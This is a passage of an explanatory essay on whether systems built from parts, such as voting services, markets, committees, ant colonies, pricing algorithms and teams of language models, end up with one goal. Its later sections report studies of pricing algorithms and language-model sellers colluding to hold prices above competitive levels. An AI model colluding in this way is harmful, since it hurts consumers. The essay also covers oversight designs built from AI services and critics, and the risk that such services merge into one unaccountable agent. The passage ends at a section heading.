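A simple vote can leave a composite without any consistent goal. Suppose the shop needs a new storeroom, and three services vote on three designs: racks, shelves and bins. One service scores the designs by cost and ranks them racks, shelves, bins. Another scores by how quickly staff can find products and ranks them shelves, bins, racks. The third scores by how little stock gets broken and ranks them bins, racks, shelves.

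Racks beat shelves, shelves beat bins, and bins beat racks, each by two votes to one. A utility function for the whole would have to give racks a higher number than shelves, shelves a higher number than bins, and bins a higher number than racks, which is impossible. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century.

Now suppose the software holds one vote between two designs and another between the winner and the remaining design.

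| First vote | Winner of first vote | Final choice | Final choice if the services look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks or shelves | Racks | Bins | Shelves |
| Shelves or bins | Shelves | Racks | Bins |
| Bins or racks | Bins | Shelves | Racks |

If each service votes only on the two designs in front of it, the design that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the storeroom's design. An observer who saw only the final choice might conclude that the composite prefers bins, when the choice actually resulted from the voting order set in the scheduling software.

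Foresight can change the result, but the result still depends on the order. In the first row, a cost service that looked ahead would predict that racks would lose to bins, the design it ranks last. It would therefore vote for shelves, which would then beat bins.

The problem extends beyond majority voting. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a rule for combining rankings can meet three reasonable conditions only by copying the ranking of a single voter. The rule has to produce a consistent group ranking from any set of individual rankings, rank one option above another whenever every voter does, and compare two options without regard to how the voters rank the others.

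Cycles can cost the shop money. Suppose the shop has racks, and a builder offers to replace them with bins for a small fee. Two of the three services approve. The builder then offers to replace the bins with shelves, and the shelves with racks, each for another fee, and wins both votes. The shop has paid three fees and is back to its original racks. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, discusses the argument that rational preferences don't form cycles because cycles allow this kind of exploitation.

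An operator who noticed the losses would have a reason to repair the system, but a repair may not produce a consistent goal. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. The cycle remains because the agent still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace thinks such failures are probably less common than successful repairs, but doesn't know by how much.

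### When a group does have one utility function

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that describes the opposite case. Suppose that every member of a group meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and that the group's own preferences meet them too. Suppose also that whenever all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent as well. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions:

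$$U_{\text{group}} = c + w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + \dots + w_n u_n$$

If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever every member likes it at least as much and at least one member likes it more, the weights can all be positive.

Applying this to the storeroom requires utilities, not just rankings, because the sum depends on how strongly each service prefers one design to another. The table gives each service's utilities and two possible totals.

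| | Racks | Shelves | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost service | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Speed service | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Breakage service | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total with equal weights | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| Total if breakage counts double | 22 | 18 | 24 |

With equal weights, the composite picks shelves, whatever order the designs come in. If breakage counts double, it picks bins. Either way, it now behaves like one agent. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and if the owner sets them, the composite's goal is an assigned one.

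Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group is rational and describes what its goal would then look like. It doesn't show, as is sometimes thought, that a group of rational agents will become one rational agent, and it gives the services no reason to stop voting in circles. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. If the services disagreed about how likely a flood was, they might all approve the same design for incompatible reasons, and there might be no weighted sum that matched their unanimous choices.

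### Why a market is not one big trader

Markets are a natural test, because they can be hard to exploit and consist of traders who each know what they want. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that the rationality of individual traders implies surprisingly little about a market's total demand. Demand changes continuously with prices, doubling every price has no effect, and the value of what the traders want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell. Within a wide range of prices, almost any pattern that meets these conditions could come from a group of rational traders. A single rational trader is much more predictable. A trader who buys tea when they could have afforded coffee won't switch to coffee while they can still afford tea, but a market's total demand can shift in the equivalent way. Alan Kirman argued in 1992 that economists therefore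 had no good justification for modelling an economy as one representative individual. He noted that such an individual could even prefer one situation to another when everyone it represented preferred the other.

One reason a single goal can fail to describe a market is that what the market buys depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders. Suppose one trader spends everything on tea and another spends everything on coffee, and both drinks cost 5 dollars a packet. If each trader has 100 dollars, they buy 20 packets of each. If the tea drinker has 150 dollars and the coffee drinker has 50, they buy 30 packets of tea and 10 of coffee, although prices and total wealth are the same. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes the distribution of wealth as a hidden state. Past trades change who has the money, which changes what the market buys next, even if prices return to their old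 level.

### Committees whose members hold vetoes

Wentworth uses this idea to describe a wider class of systems. For example, suppose a two-person committee changes its pizza order only if both members agree. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee will refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

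Such a committee has incomplete preferences. It keeps whichever of the two pizzas it has, whereas an indifferent agent would be willing to swap them for free. Unlike the storeroom vote, it has no cycle that an outsider could exploit. Wentworth argues that a committee whose members all have a veto can represent any set of preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. A market works similarly, since no trader has to accept a deal that makes them worse off.

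The shop would behave like this if its buyer and reviewer both had to approve any change of supplier, and the buyer cared about price while the reviewer cared about quality. Between a cheap supplier and a good one, the shop would keep whichever it started with. Neither "low prices" nor "high quality" would predict both cases. The shop would be an assembly, because we could predict its behaviour only if we knew which supplier it started with and what the buyer and reviewer each wanted.

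Thornley distinguishes *gaps* of this kind from ties by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if it gains an eleventh dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. A utility function can represent ties but not such gaps.

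### Trading the vetoes away

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees are stable, after Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that the members would gain by making contracts with one another. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, using another pizza example. David gives mushroom a utility of 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John gives anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about whether anchovy is better or worse than both.

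A simplified version shows what David and John lose by using their vetoes. Half the time, they have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, but John vetoes the swap. The other half of the time, they have an anchovy pizza and can swap it for pepperoni, but David vetoes the swap. They don't know in advance which situation they will face. The table gives their average utilities for each plan they could adopt.

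| Plan | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only mushroom to anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only anchovy to pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With both vetoes in place, they refuse both swaps. If they sign a contract to give up both vetoes, each gains half a point. They get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom. They also now act as if they had a single ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

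The contract needs adjusting if the situations aren't equally likely. Suppose the anchovy pizza is three times as common as the mushroom one. If both men gave up their vetoes, David's average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25, so he would refuse to sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw. John gives up his veto for certain, while David has a one-in-three chance of losing his. They still get anchovy 75% of the time, and pepperoni replaces mushroom in the other 25%. David's average rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

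The general argument covers any case where the members agree that one option is better than another but, as a group, can't compare a third option with either. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind can then shift some probability from the worse option to the better one. If no such case remains, a utility function can describe the group's preferences. So a group that keeps making worthwhile contracts should end up acting as one agent. If economists think that real markets don't act this way, Wentworth and Lorell challenge them to explain why nobody is getting rich by arranging the missing contracts.

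They present this as an outline rather than a rigorous proof, and it depends on some demanding conditions. The members must have similar beliefs about which offers will come, negotiations must not break down, and the contract must bind John even when he would rather keep a mushroom pizza.

The most important condition for short-sighted parts concerns time. In the example, David and John consider only the pizza in front of them when they trade, but think about the future when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistently myopic". A component that was always myopic would have no reason to sign. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or training could set the preferences beforehand instead. The pressure towards a single goal would then come from outside the parts. In the shop, for example, the owner might notice that the two vetoes were costing money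 and rewrite both prompts.

### Can the gaps last?

Others deny that a capable agent has to fill the gaps in its preferences. Thornley considers the usual argument that it must. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and can't compare either with B. It can take A or move on to a choice between B and A−. It might pass up A, because it doesn't prefer A to B, and then take A−, because it doesn't prefer B to A−. It would end up with A− when it could have had A.

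Thornley proposes a rule: the agent never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. After passing up A, it takes B. The rule protects the agent from every trap of this kind while leaving the gap between A and B in place. If the agent knows which choices are coming and can plan for them, it never has to act against one of its preferences.

Thornley also replied to Wentworth and Lorell that their argument faces a dilemma. A farsighted agent can avoid the losses by planning, without filling the gaps in its preferences. A short-sighted agent may suffer the losses but doesn't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change. Thornley accepts that filling the gaps may help when a farsighted designer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. This is the relevant case for a composite of myopic parts.

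*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turned this kind of defence into a general rule. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable under its preferences, discards any that were clearly worse than another such plan at an earlier point, and may choose freely among the rest. Petersen proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow such a rule without choosing a plan that is worse by its own standards, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

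In the pizza table, refusing both swaps is worse for both David and John than accepting both, so the rule excludes it. None of the other three plans is better than another for both of them, so the rule allows all three. David and John get the benefit of the contract without having to agree on one ranking in advance.

However, an agent that chooses its plan at the beginning and then follows it looks from the outside like an agent with complete preferences. Wentworth made this objection in a comment on Petersen's work, adding that what the agent actually does matters more for safety than what it might have done. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay.

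Both descriptions are accurate, and the difference between them is testable. If the mule faces the same choice on many mornings and sometimes walks to the water, a stable preference for hay does not explain its behaviour. But if a composite makes its arbitrary choice once and then follows the plan for years, an observer will see only the plan, and a single goal may predict everything the composite does in that time.

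Petersen also asked whether many separate choices could gradually fill all the gaps. If later choices involve only options the agent had foreseen, the gaps remain. If unforeseen options appear, some gaps may close, but never all of them. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none from different groups. Then it can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. The proof for unforeseen choices leaves out chance events, but Petersen doesn't expect them to change the main conclusion.

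Keeping the gaps creates a different problem. Suppose David and John can also have a ham pizza, which David values at 2.25 and John at 1.75. As a pair, they don't prefer anchovy to ham, because John likes ham more, or pepperoni to ham, because David likes ham more. But a coin toss between anchovy and pepperoni gives David an average of 2.5 and John an average of 2, so both prefer the coin toss to ham. The pair therefore prefers a gamble to ham without preferring either of its possible results to ham. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) proved that, when an agent with incomplete preferences faces a sufficiently rich set of options, ruling out such cases conflicts with other plausible conditions, including independence. This makes incomplete preferences stranger than they first appear, but it doesn't mean that a system with them will lose money and so come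 under pressure to change.

### Will anyone keep the services separate?

Even if a composite can remain an assembly, its owners may not want it to. Richard Ngo's objections in *Comments on CAIS* are mostly about this. He sees a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

One of these objections concerns the people who work between the services. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy that one AI system recommends or on the way another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep paying for one. Ngo expects the narrow systems to merge into a single system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant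 than other threats.

Drexler's strongest points depend on having someone to compare rival proposals and an outsider to check one part against another. If the executive is replaced by a rule that always picks the plan with the highest expected profit, that rule supplies the standard that the services' own scores lacked. The company as a whole then pursues profit, even if the services are as competitive and narrow as before. That goal would be assigned, but nobody would be left in a good position to notice if it was bad.

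Ngo guesses that Drexler would answer the earlier worry about a farsighted overseer by proposing to build that overseer, the service that combines all the others, from bounded services too. They would then disagree about whether dividing the work this way is competitive. Ngo gives two reasons to doubt that it is. First, many tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo's example is writing the comments on Drexler's ideas, which required keeping an overall impression of those ideas in mind throughout. Second, different services may need many of the same abilities, in which case one system that can learn any task would be more efficient.

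Language models have given both sides some support. Drexler accepted in 2023 that they showed how a single system could have very broad abilities. This weakened the earlier argument that a general agent would be much more complicated to build than a set of services. Drexler also warned that models that can imitate many kinds of people could easily act out the worst kinds of agent, regardless of what rationality requires. He thought general agents would probably be built even though they offered little that services could not. But people were using these general models for narrow tasks, much as predicted in the 2019 report.

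Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, argues that systems with many components have since become dominant and describes how they could handle very large projects. Several AI systems propose competing plans, and others criticise those plans. People choose a plan with help from AI advisers, specialised systems carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets, and further systems check the results. The essay compares this to how human organisations build spacecraft without anyone understanding the whole project. It also argues that rivals and critics with different roles would find it hard to collude, so the structure could be trustworthy even if some components weren't.

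The design keeps people in the role that Ngo expects companies to eliminate. The essay explains how a composite could avoid becoming one agent, but says little about why a company in a hurry would keep paying for the people who choose between plans. One possible reason, which Grace offers, is that customers may prefer systems that push towards an outcome only in familiar ways, because an agent that pursues its goal by any available route tends to have harmful side effects when the goal is slightly wrong. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. However, this preference protects outsiders only to the extent that the side effects also harm the customer.

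Drexler gives a further reason for optimism in *The Resource Frame* (2025). Evolution favoured organisms that kept themselves alive, whereas training adjusts a model to do well on its tasks, not to survive. This describes the training of a single model reasonably well, but it applies less well to composites, because companies keep the ones that make money and replace the rest, and a composite has to stay in use to be copied. Drexler allowed for something similar in his 2019 report, which described "tropisms", tendencies that a whole system can have without being an agent.

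## What do ant colonies and pricing algorithms show?

In the storeroom vote, each service had a consistent ranking, but the group's choices formed a cycle. Some ant colonies show the opposite pattern, choosing consistently even though their members choose inconsistently when alone.

### How a colony chooses a nest

A colony of 50 to 200 *Temnothorax* ants can live inside a nutshell. When their nest is badly damaged, scouts look for a new one. If enough scouts gather at the same site, they carry the rest of the colony there.

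Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes how Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt tested these choices in 2009. They offered 26 colonies two artificial nests. Nest A had a dark interior, which these ants prefer, but a wide entrance, which is hard to defend. Nest B had a narrow entrance but a bright interior. The colonies split about equally between them. The researchers then added a decoy, a third nest clearly worse than one of the first two. One decoy resembled nest B but was even brighter inside.

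Many animals choose differently between two options when a decoy, a third and inferior option, is added. Honeybees and hummingbirds that like two sources of nectar equally, for example, can start to favour one of them when a worse source appears. A single utility function over the options can't explain this switch, because it assigns the original two the same values with or without the decoy. In Edwards and Pratt's experiment, decoys had no effect on the ant colonies' choices.

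Sasaki and Pratt (2011, *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*) gave isolated ants and whole colonies a choice between two main nests and a decoy. The isolated ants' preference between the main nests changed depending on the decoy, while the colonies' preference stayed the same.

The likely explanation is that a lone ant visits several nests and compares them, and a decoy distorts the comparison. In a colony, most scouts know only one nest. The better the nest, the sooner a scout starts leading others to it, and those recruits do the same. This lets the colony in effect compare nests without any ant having to do so. Suppose two scouts find a good nest and two others find a poor one. If the number of ants doubles every 20 minutes at the good nest and every 30 minutes at the poor one, after an hour the good nest will have 16 ants and the poor one 8.

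*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* tested whether ant colonies can choose between nests when no single ant compares them. Automatic doors kept ants that had visited one nest out of the other, and the colonies still chose quickly and accurately. The University of Bristol reports that, in an experiment with tagged ants, colonies also chose the better nest even though very few ants compared the two.

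The timing of decisions also fits this explanation. In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) found that lone ants took longer to choose between two nests than to accept a single one. Colonies were faster with two nests than with one, probably because scouts assessed both at once and the colony moved as soon as either had enough support.

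Colonies don't always choose better than lone ants. In the same experiment, lone ants chose the poor nest about 16% of the time and colonies about 18%. The colony's advantage appears when there are more options. In earlier work, lone ants chose much less accurately among four good and four poor nests than between one of each, while colonies did equally well in both cases. On very easy choices, lone ants can do better than colonies. National Geographic describes an experiment where ants chose between a dark nest and a lit one. When the difference in brightness was greatest, lone ants chose the dark nest 90% of the time, while colonies never did better than 80%.

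Recruitment, in which members attract others to the option they have chosen, can also make a group inconsistent. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) modelled this in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*. In their model, the strength of attraction that gave the best choices depended on the number of options, so adding options could change the group's preference.

The comparison with lone ants also needs care because, as Sasaki and colleagues note, workers rarely decide alone and did not evolve to do so. A scout in a colony usually knows only one nest, so it doesn't have to compare nests, which is what misleads an isolated ant. Testing parts separately can therefore reveal a weakness that the whole doesn't have. It can also miss a problem in the whole, as with the language-model agents that settled on a word they disfavoured.

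### What natural selection contributes

Colonies also respond sensibly when someone disturbs the outcome. If researchers divide a colony equally between two identical nests, the ants reunite in the one that contains the queen. If one nest is darker, they reunite there, even if they have to move the queen. The goal of housing the whole colony in a good nest predicts both results, while a fixed habit of gathering around the queen predicts only the first.

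Natural selection helps explain why colonies behave as if they had this goal. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision speed in acorn ants* notes that how quickly and accurately a colony chooses a nest can affect its survival. Workers pass on their genes mainly by helping the colony reproduce, so selection favours workers whose behaviour leads to good decisions by the colony. *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* adds that animal groups get prompt, clear feedback on choices that affect their survival, while feedback to human groups is often late and ambiguous.

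An engineered system may lack both this history and this feedback. For example, nobody discards ordering pipelines like the shop's for making inconsistent orders. A chain that copied its most profitable pipelines would be selecting whole systems, but only for profit and only over a few quarters. The ants show that simple parts can form a whole with consistent preferences, but they give much less reason to expect this from parts an engineer has only just connected.

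### Algorithms that respond to a price cut

Unlike the ants in a colony, pricing algorithms are rivals, and they aren't selected for how well they do as a group. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors simulated a market with two sellers, each using Q-learning. In every round, each algorithm saw both sellers' previous prices and chose one of 15 prices. The discount factor was 0.95, so these algorithms were far from short-sighted.

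The competitive price in this market was about 1.47. At that price, neither seller could raise its current profit by changing only its own price. A monopolist controlling both sellers would have charged about 1.93. The algorithms settled on prices well above the competitive price and gained about 85% of the extra profit a monopolist would have made.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The rival lowered its price too, and both prices later returned to their old level. The researchers interpreted the rival's cut as punishment, a response that makes the original cut unprofitable.

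In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of algorithms. The average price was 1.775 before the forced cut. After it, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs. The average fall was 0.303, almost exactly the distance to the competitive price. In 98% of pairs, both prices returned to their earlier pattern, after 4.7 rounds on average. The cut earned the seller an extra 0.035 in the first round but cost it 0.208 in later rounds, after discounting, for a net loss of 0.173.

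### High prices without punishment

Sellers can also reach high prices without responding to their rivals' prices. Hansen, Misra and Pai showed this in 2021 with *bandit* algorithms, which try different actions, record the reward from each and increasingly choose the most rewarding one. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes their market as having two sellers and linear demand, meaning that sales change in proportion to prices.

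Suppose, for example, that the product costs nothing to make and each seller's sales equal 12, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price.

| Own price | Rival's price | Own sales | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 35 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 9 | 40.5 |

The competitive price is 4. A seller that raises its price to 5 while its rival stays at 4 earns 30 instead of 32. But if both try 5 in the same round, each earns 35. A seller that doesn't record its rival's price will attribute the higher profit to its own price. If the two sellers keep trying the same prices at the same time, both will find that 6 earns the most, which is the price a monopolist would choose.

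Pricing algorithms' trials can become correlated without any communication. Two copies of the same algorithm that start the same way and get the same results will choose the same next price. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Hansen and colleagues' result depends on demand having little random noise. With more noise, the sellers get different results and their trials no longer match.

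Researchers disagree about how much this correlation depends on outside factors. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites two other studies from the same year in which independent price trials led to competitive prices. But its own analysis finds that correlation can develop even when sellers experiment independently at first. Each seller repeatedly estimates demand without including the rival's price, then sets the price that looks best, and this process leads the sellers' prices to move together.

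In the small example, nothing keeps the price at 6 if one seller cuts its price. If someone forces one seller to charge 4.5, it earns 40.5 instead of 36, so its records now show that the lower price earns more. The rival doesn't respond in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. Once the sellers' trials no longer match, each can learn the true effect of its own price, and prices can fall towards 4.

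A group *arrives at* an outcome if its members' ordinary behaviour leads there. It *defends* the outcome if its members respond to threats in ways that protect it, for example by making a price cut unprofitable. The price alone doesn't show which is happening. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a study in which pricing software raised profit margins only in markets with more than one petrol station. This suggests that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show whether any station's software punished price cuts.

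### Is a return to the old price a defence?

The recovery test is whether an outcome returns after a disturbance, and Calvano's algorithms pass it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level for one round. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival lowered its price, and the pair then returned to its old pattern, much as it had after a price cut. Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same kind of market.

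This is hard to explain if the pair's goal is to keep prices high, because the forced change raised them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a punishment rule could respond to any departure from an agreed price, including a rise, but they found a simpler explanation for the return. Once learning stops, the last two prices determine the next two. Each seller has 15 possible prices, which makes 225 combinations, and each combination eventually leads to a repeating pattern. In 914 pairs, all 225 combinations led to the same pattern, so prices would have returned after any disturbance.

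Algorithms with random numbers in place of learned values returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time. The trained pairs did so 99% of the time, and took about 5 rounds instead of 14. Because prices often return even without training, a return to the old price is weaker evidence of a defence than it first appears.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for a defence in two other ways. They paired algorithms with a program that kept its price high until its partner undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. About 77% of the algorithms undercut this program within four rounds, although its price would otherwise have stayed high. The researchers also calculated the most profitable way to exploit each algorithm's partner, allowing for the partner's responses, and found that it raised profits by 17.5% on average. In the main experiment, they trained every pair for a fixed number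 of steps. In five further pairs, which they trained until the policies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain was still 10.4%. A single-round price cut was unprofitable against these algorithms, but better-planned deviations could still raise profits.

The high prices also depended on which algorithms were paired. With learning off, algorithms scored 0.669 with their training partners but only 0.134 with new partners, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the algorithms had no individual strategy of punishment. That alone would not rule out a system-level goal, which can lie in the connections between parts. The stronger evidence against one is that the pairs responded in the same way to helpful and harmful changes, as Flint's ball in a valley does.

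The result changes somewhat if the algorithms keep learning. Calvano and colleagues found that when the algorithms changed partners, their extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% of the monopoly level, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. An observer who counts the learning process as part of the system will therefore see more recovery than one who studies only the finished algorithms.

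Other algorithms may defend high prices more effectively. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied learners that maximised their average profit over time and could set any price rather than choose from a short list. When these learners cooperated successfully, they used punishments that discouraged deviations. Where punishments did not support the high prices, the gain from deviating was typically only hundredths of a percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their conclusions to algorithms that store a separate value for each situation in a table, so the two results are compatible.

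### What if the future has no weight?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used a discount factor of 0.95 throughout, so their experiments don't directly show what short-sighted sellers would do. But their figures show how much the defence depends on foresight. A seller that gave no weight to the future would count the gain of 0.035 from cutting its price but not the later loss of 0.208, so the same response from its rival would no longer deter the cut.

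Punishing a rival doesn't require foresight. A seller can follow a fixed rule such as "if the rival's price was low last time, charge a low price now." Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote such rules by hand, and the rules worked in the same simulated market. But a punishment deters a seller only if something makes future losses affect its present choice. In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues used the effect of the discount factor on prices as evidence that their algorithms were genuinely colluding.

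Short-sighted sellers can still charge high prices for other reasons. The bandit algorithms compare only the immediate profits from different prices, and correlated trials can mislead them. Out-of-date records can also mislead a seller. In the small example, suppose a seller once tried a price of 4.5 when its rival charged 3, and earned 27. Both sellers now charge 6 and earn 36. A cut to 4.5 would bring in 40.5, but the seller's records still show 27 for that price, so the seller never tries 4.5 again. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices without punishment, because they don't update their estimates for the alternatives.

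Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) tested short-sighted learners with these missing updates added. When each learner updated its estimates for every price, not only the one it had charged, prices fell to the competitive level. In the example, the seller would replace its old estimate of 27 with 40.5 and then cut its price. The high prices came from the learners' failure to evaluate the prices they had not charged, so they had no shared outcome to defend.

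### Language models as sellers

Pricing algorithms such as Q-learning need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that language models can work from written instructions in many markets, which makes them plausible candidates for setting real prices.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in simulated markets with two and three sellers and found prices above the competitive level in both. The most collusive model accurately reported that it intended to cooperate. In that case, the individual sellers may have had the goal, which would explain the high prices without a group goal.

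Language models can also limit competition without raising prices together. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which language models acting as firms sold several products and kept a memory of earlier rounds. They divided the market by specialising in different products, although they could not communicate directly.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments on pricing algorithms use identical or very similar sellers. Real firms use different models, instructions and information. Copies of one model may choose the same high price simply because they respond alike to the same instructions. To test whether they defend that price, researchers could force one copy to lower its price for several rounds and, in a separate run, to raise it. They could also replace one copy with a different model. If the other sellers make the cuts unprofitable,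 accept the increases and find another way to keep prices high with the new seller, they are probably defending high prices.

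## What do experiments with teams of language models show?

Most teams of language models work on a common task, whereas sellers in a market are rivals. The models in a team usually also remember earlier rounds or messages, so they are not strictly short-sighted. Experiments with such teams therefore can't show that short-sighted parts give a system a goal of its own, but they can show whether a team's behaviour has a structure that its members' individual behaviour lacks, and what happens to an assigned goal when several agents divide the work.

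### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

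A sensible strategy for one player is to keep guessing the middle of the remaining range, but ten agents that all do this can get stuck. If the target is 83, ten guesses of 8 add up to 80, which is too low, and ten guesses of 9 add up to 90, which is too high. The group can alternate between 8 and 9 forever. It would win if seven agents stayed at 8 and three moved to 9, but no agent knows which three should move. When Riedl simulated simple programs that all searched this way, they generally won only if the target was divisible by the group size.

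Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the characters and asked each agent to think about what the others might guess and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

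### Information that only the whole carries

Riedl looked for *synergy*, which is information that several parts carry jointly but none carries alone. For example, a staircase lamp might have a switch on each floor and be on whenever the switches are in different positions. If both positions are random, seeing one switch doesn't help you guess whether the lamp is on, but seeing both lets you work it out. The opposite is *redundancy*, as when two thermometers in the same room give the same information.

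Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For each pair of agents, Riedl split the information that their current guesses give about their next guesses into four parts:

$$I(X_i, X_j; T_{ij}) = U_i + U_j + R_{ij} + S_{ij}$$

Here $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the current guesses, and $T_{ij}$ is the pair of guesses in the next round. $U_i$ is the information that only agent $i$ provides, $U_j$ is what only agent $j$ provides, $R_{ij}$ is what either provides on its own, and $S_{ij}$ is the synergy. If we predict the lamp from the two switches instead, $S_{ij}$ is 1 bit and the other terms are 0.

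Another measure concerns the group's error $V$, the difference between its sum and the target:

$$I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

The measure is positive if the current error gives more information about the next error than the members' guesses do when the information from each guess is added up. It can miss synergy in groups whose members carry the same information, because it subtracts that information once for each member. Riedl sorted errors into two categories, so the current error can give at most 1 bit of information about the next. If each of ten guesses carried the same 0.2 bits, the formula would subtract 2 bits and the result would be negative.

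Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and how much better they predict it than the best pair of the three does. A group that swings between 80 and 90 is also easy to predict, so Riedl compared the scores with scores from shuffled versions of the same games. The shuffling moved rounds in blocks of two, which preserves a simple back-and-forth pattern but breaks up longer patterns.

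### Stable groups that won no more often

| | Plain prompt | Characters | Characters and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the next error better than in shuffled games | No | No | Yes |

Only the prompt to think about others produced stable groups whose members' guesses carried information about the shared task. Riedl describes these groups as integrated and goal-directed. Members also differed more consistently in how high they guessed. One agent chose 8 to cover the lower numbers in case others picked 9 or 10.

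However, synergy between pairs was least common in these groups, and data from three agents predicted the next error no better than data from the best pair among them. Their stability came mostly from agents lining up with the same public feedback. These groups were more orderly than the others, but that is weak evidence of a complex pattern found only in the whole group.

The stable groups did not win significantly more often either. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and found no reliable benefit from telling agents to think about others. Compared with characters alone, adding this instruction raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 59% to 61% but lowered that of Qwen3 from 71% to 58%. Success also fell for the other two models. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in circles about what the others might be doing. Riedl reduced this by telling them to repeat their last guess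 if they kept reconsidering it.

With GPT-4.1, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both tended to do better. This makes sense because the agents in the game need to respond to the same target without all responding in the same way.

Because the games are short, the measurements are sensitive to how the data are analysed. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and removed steady trends, synergy between pairs appeared under the plain and persona prompts but not under the third prompt. When he instead removed the behaviour expected from the simple search programs, synergy appeared only under the third prompt. The ranking of the prompts depends partly on what counts as ordinary behaviour.

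### Why synergy is not yet a goal

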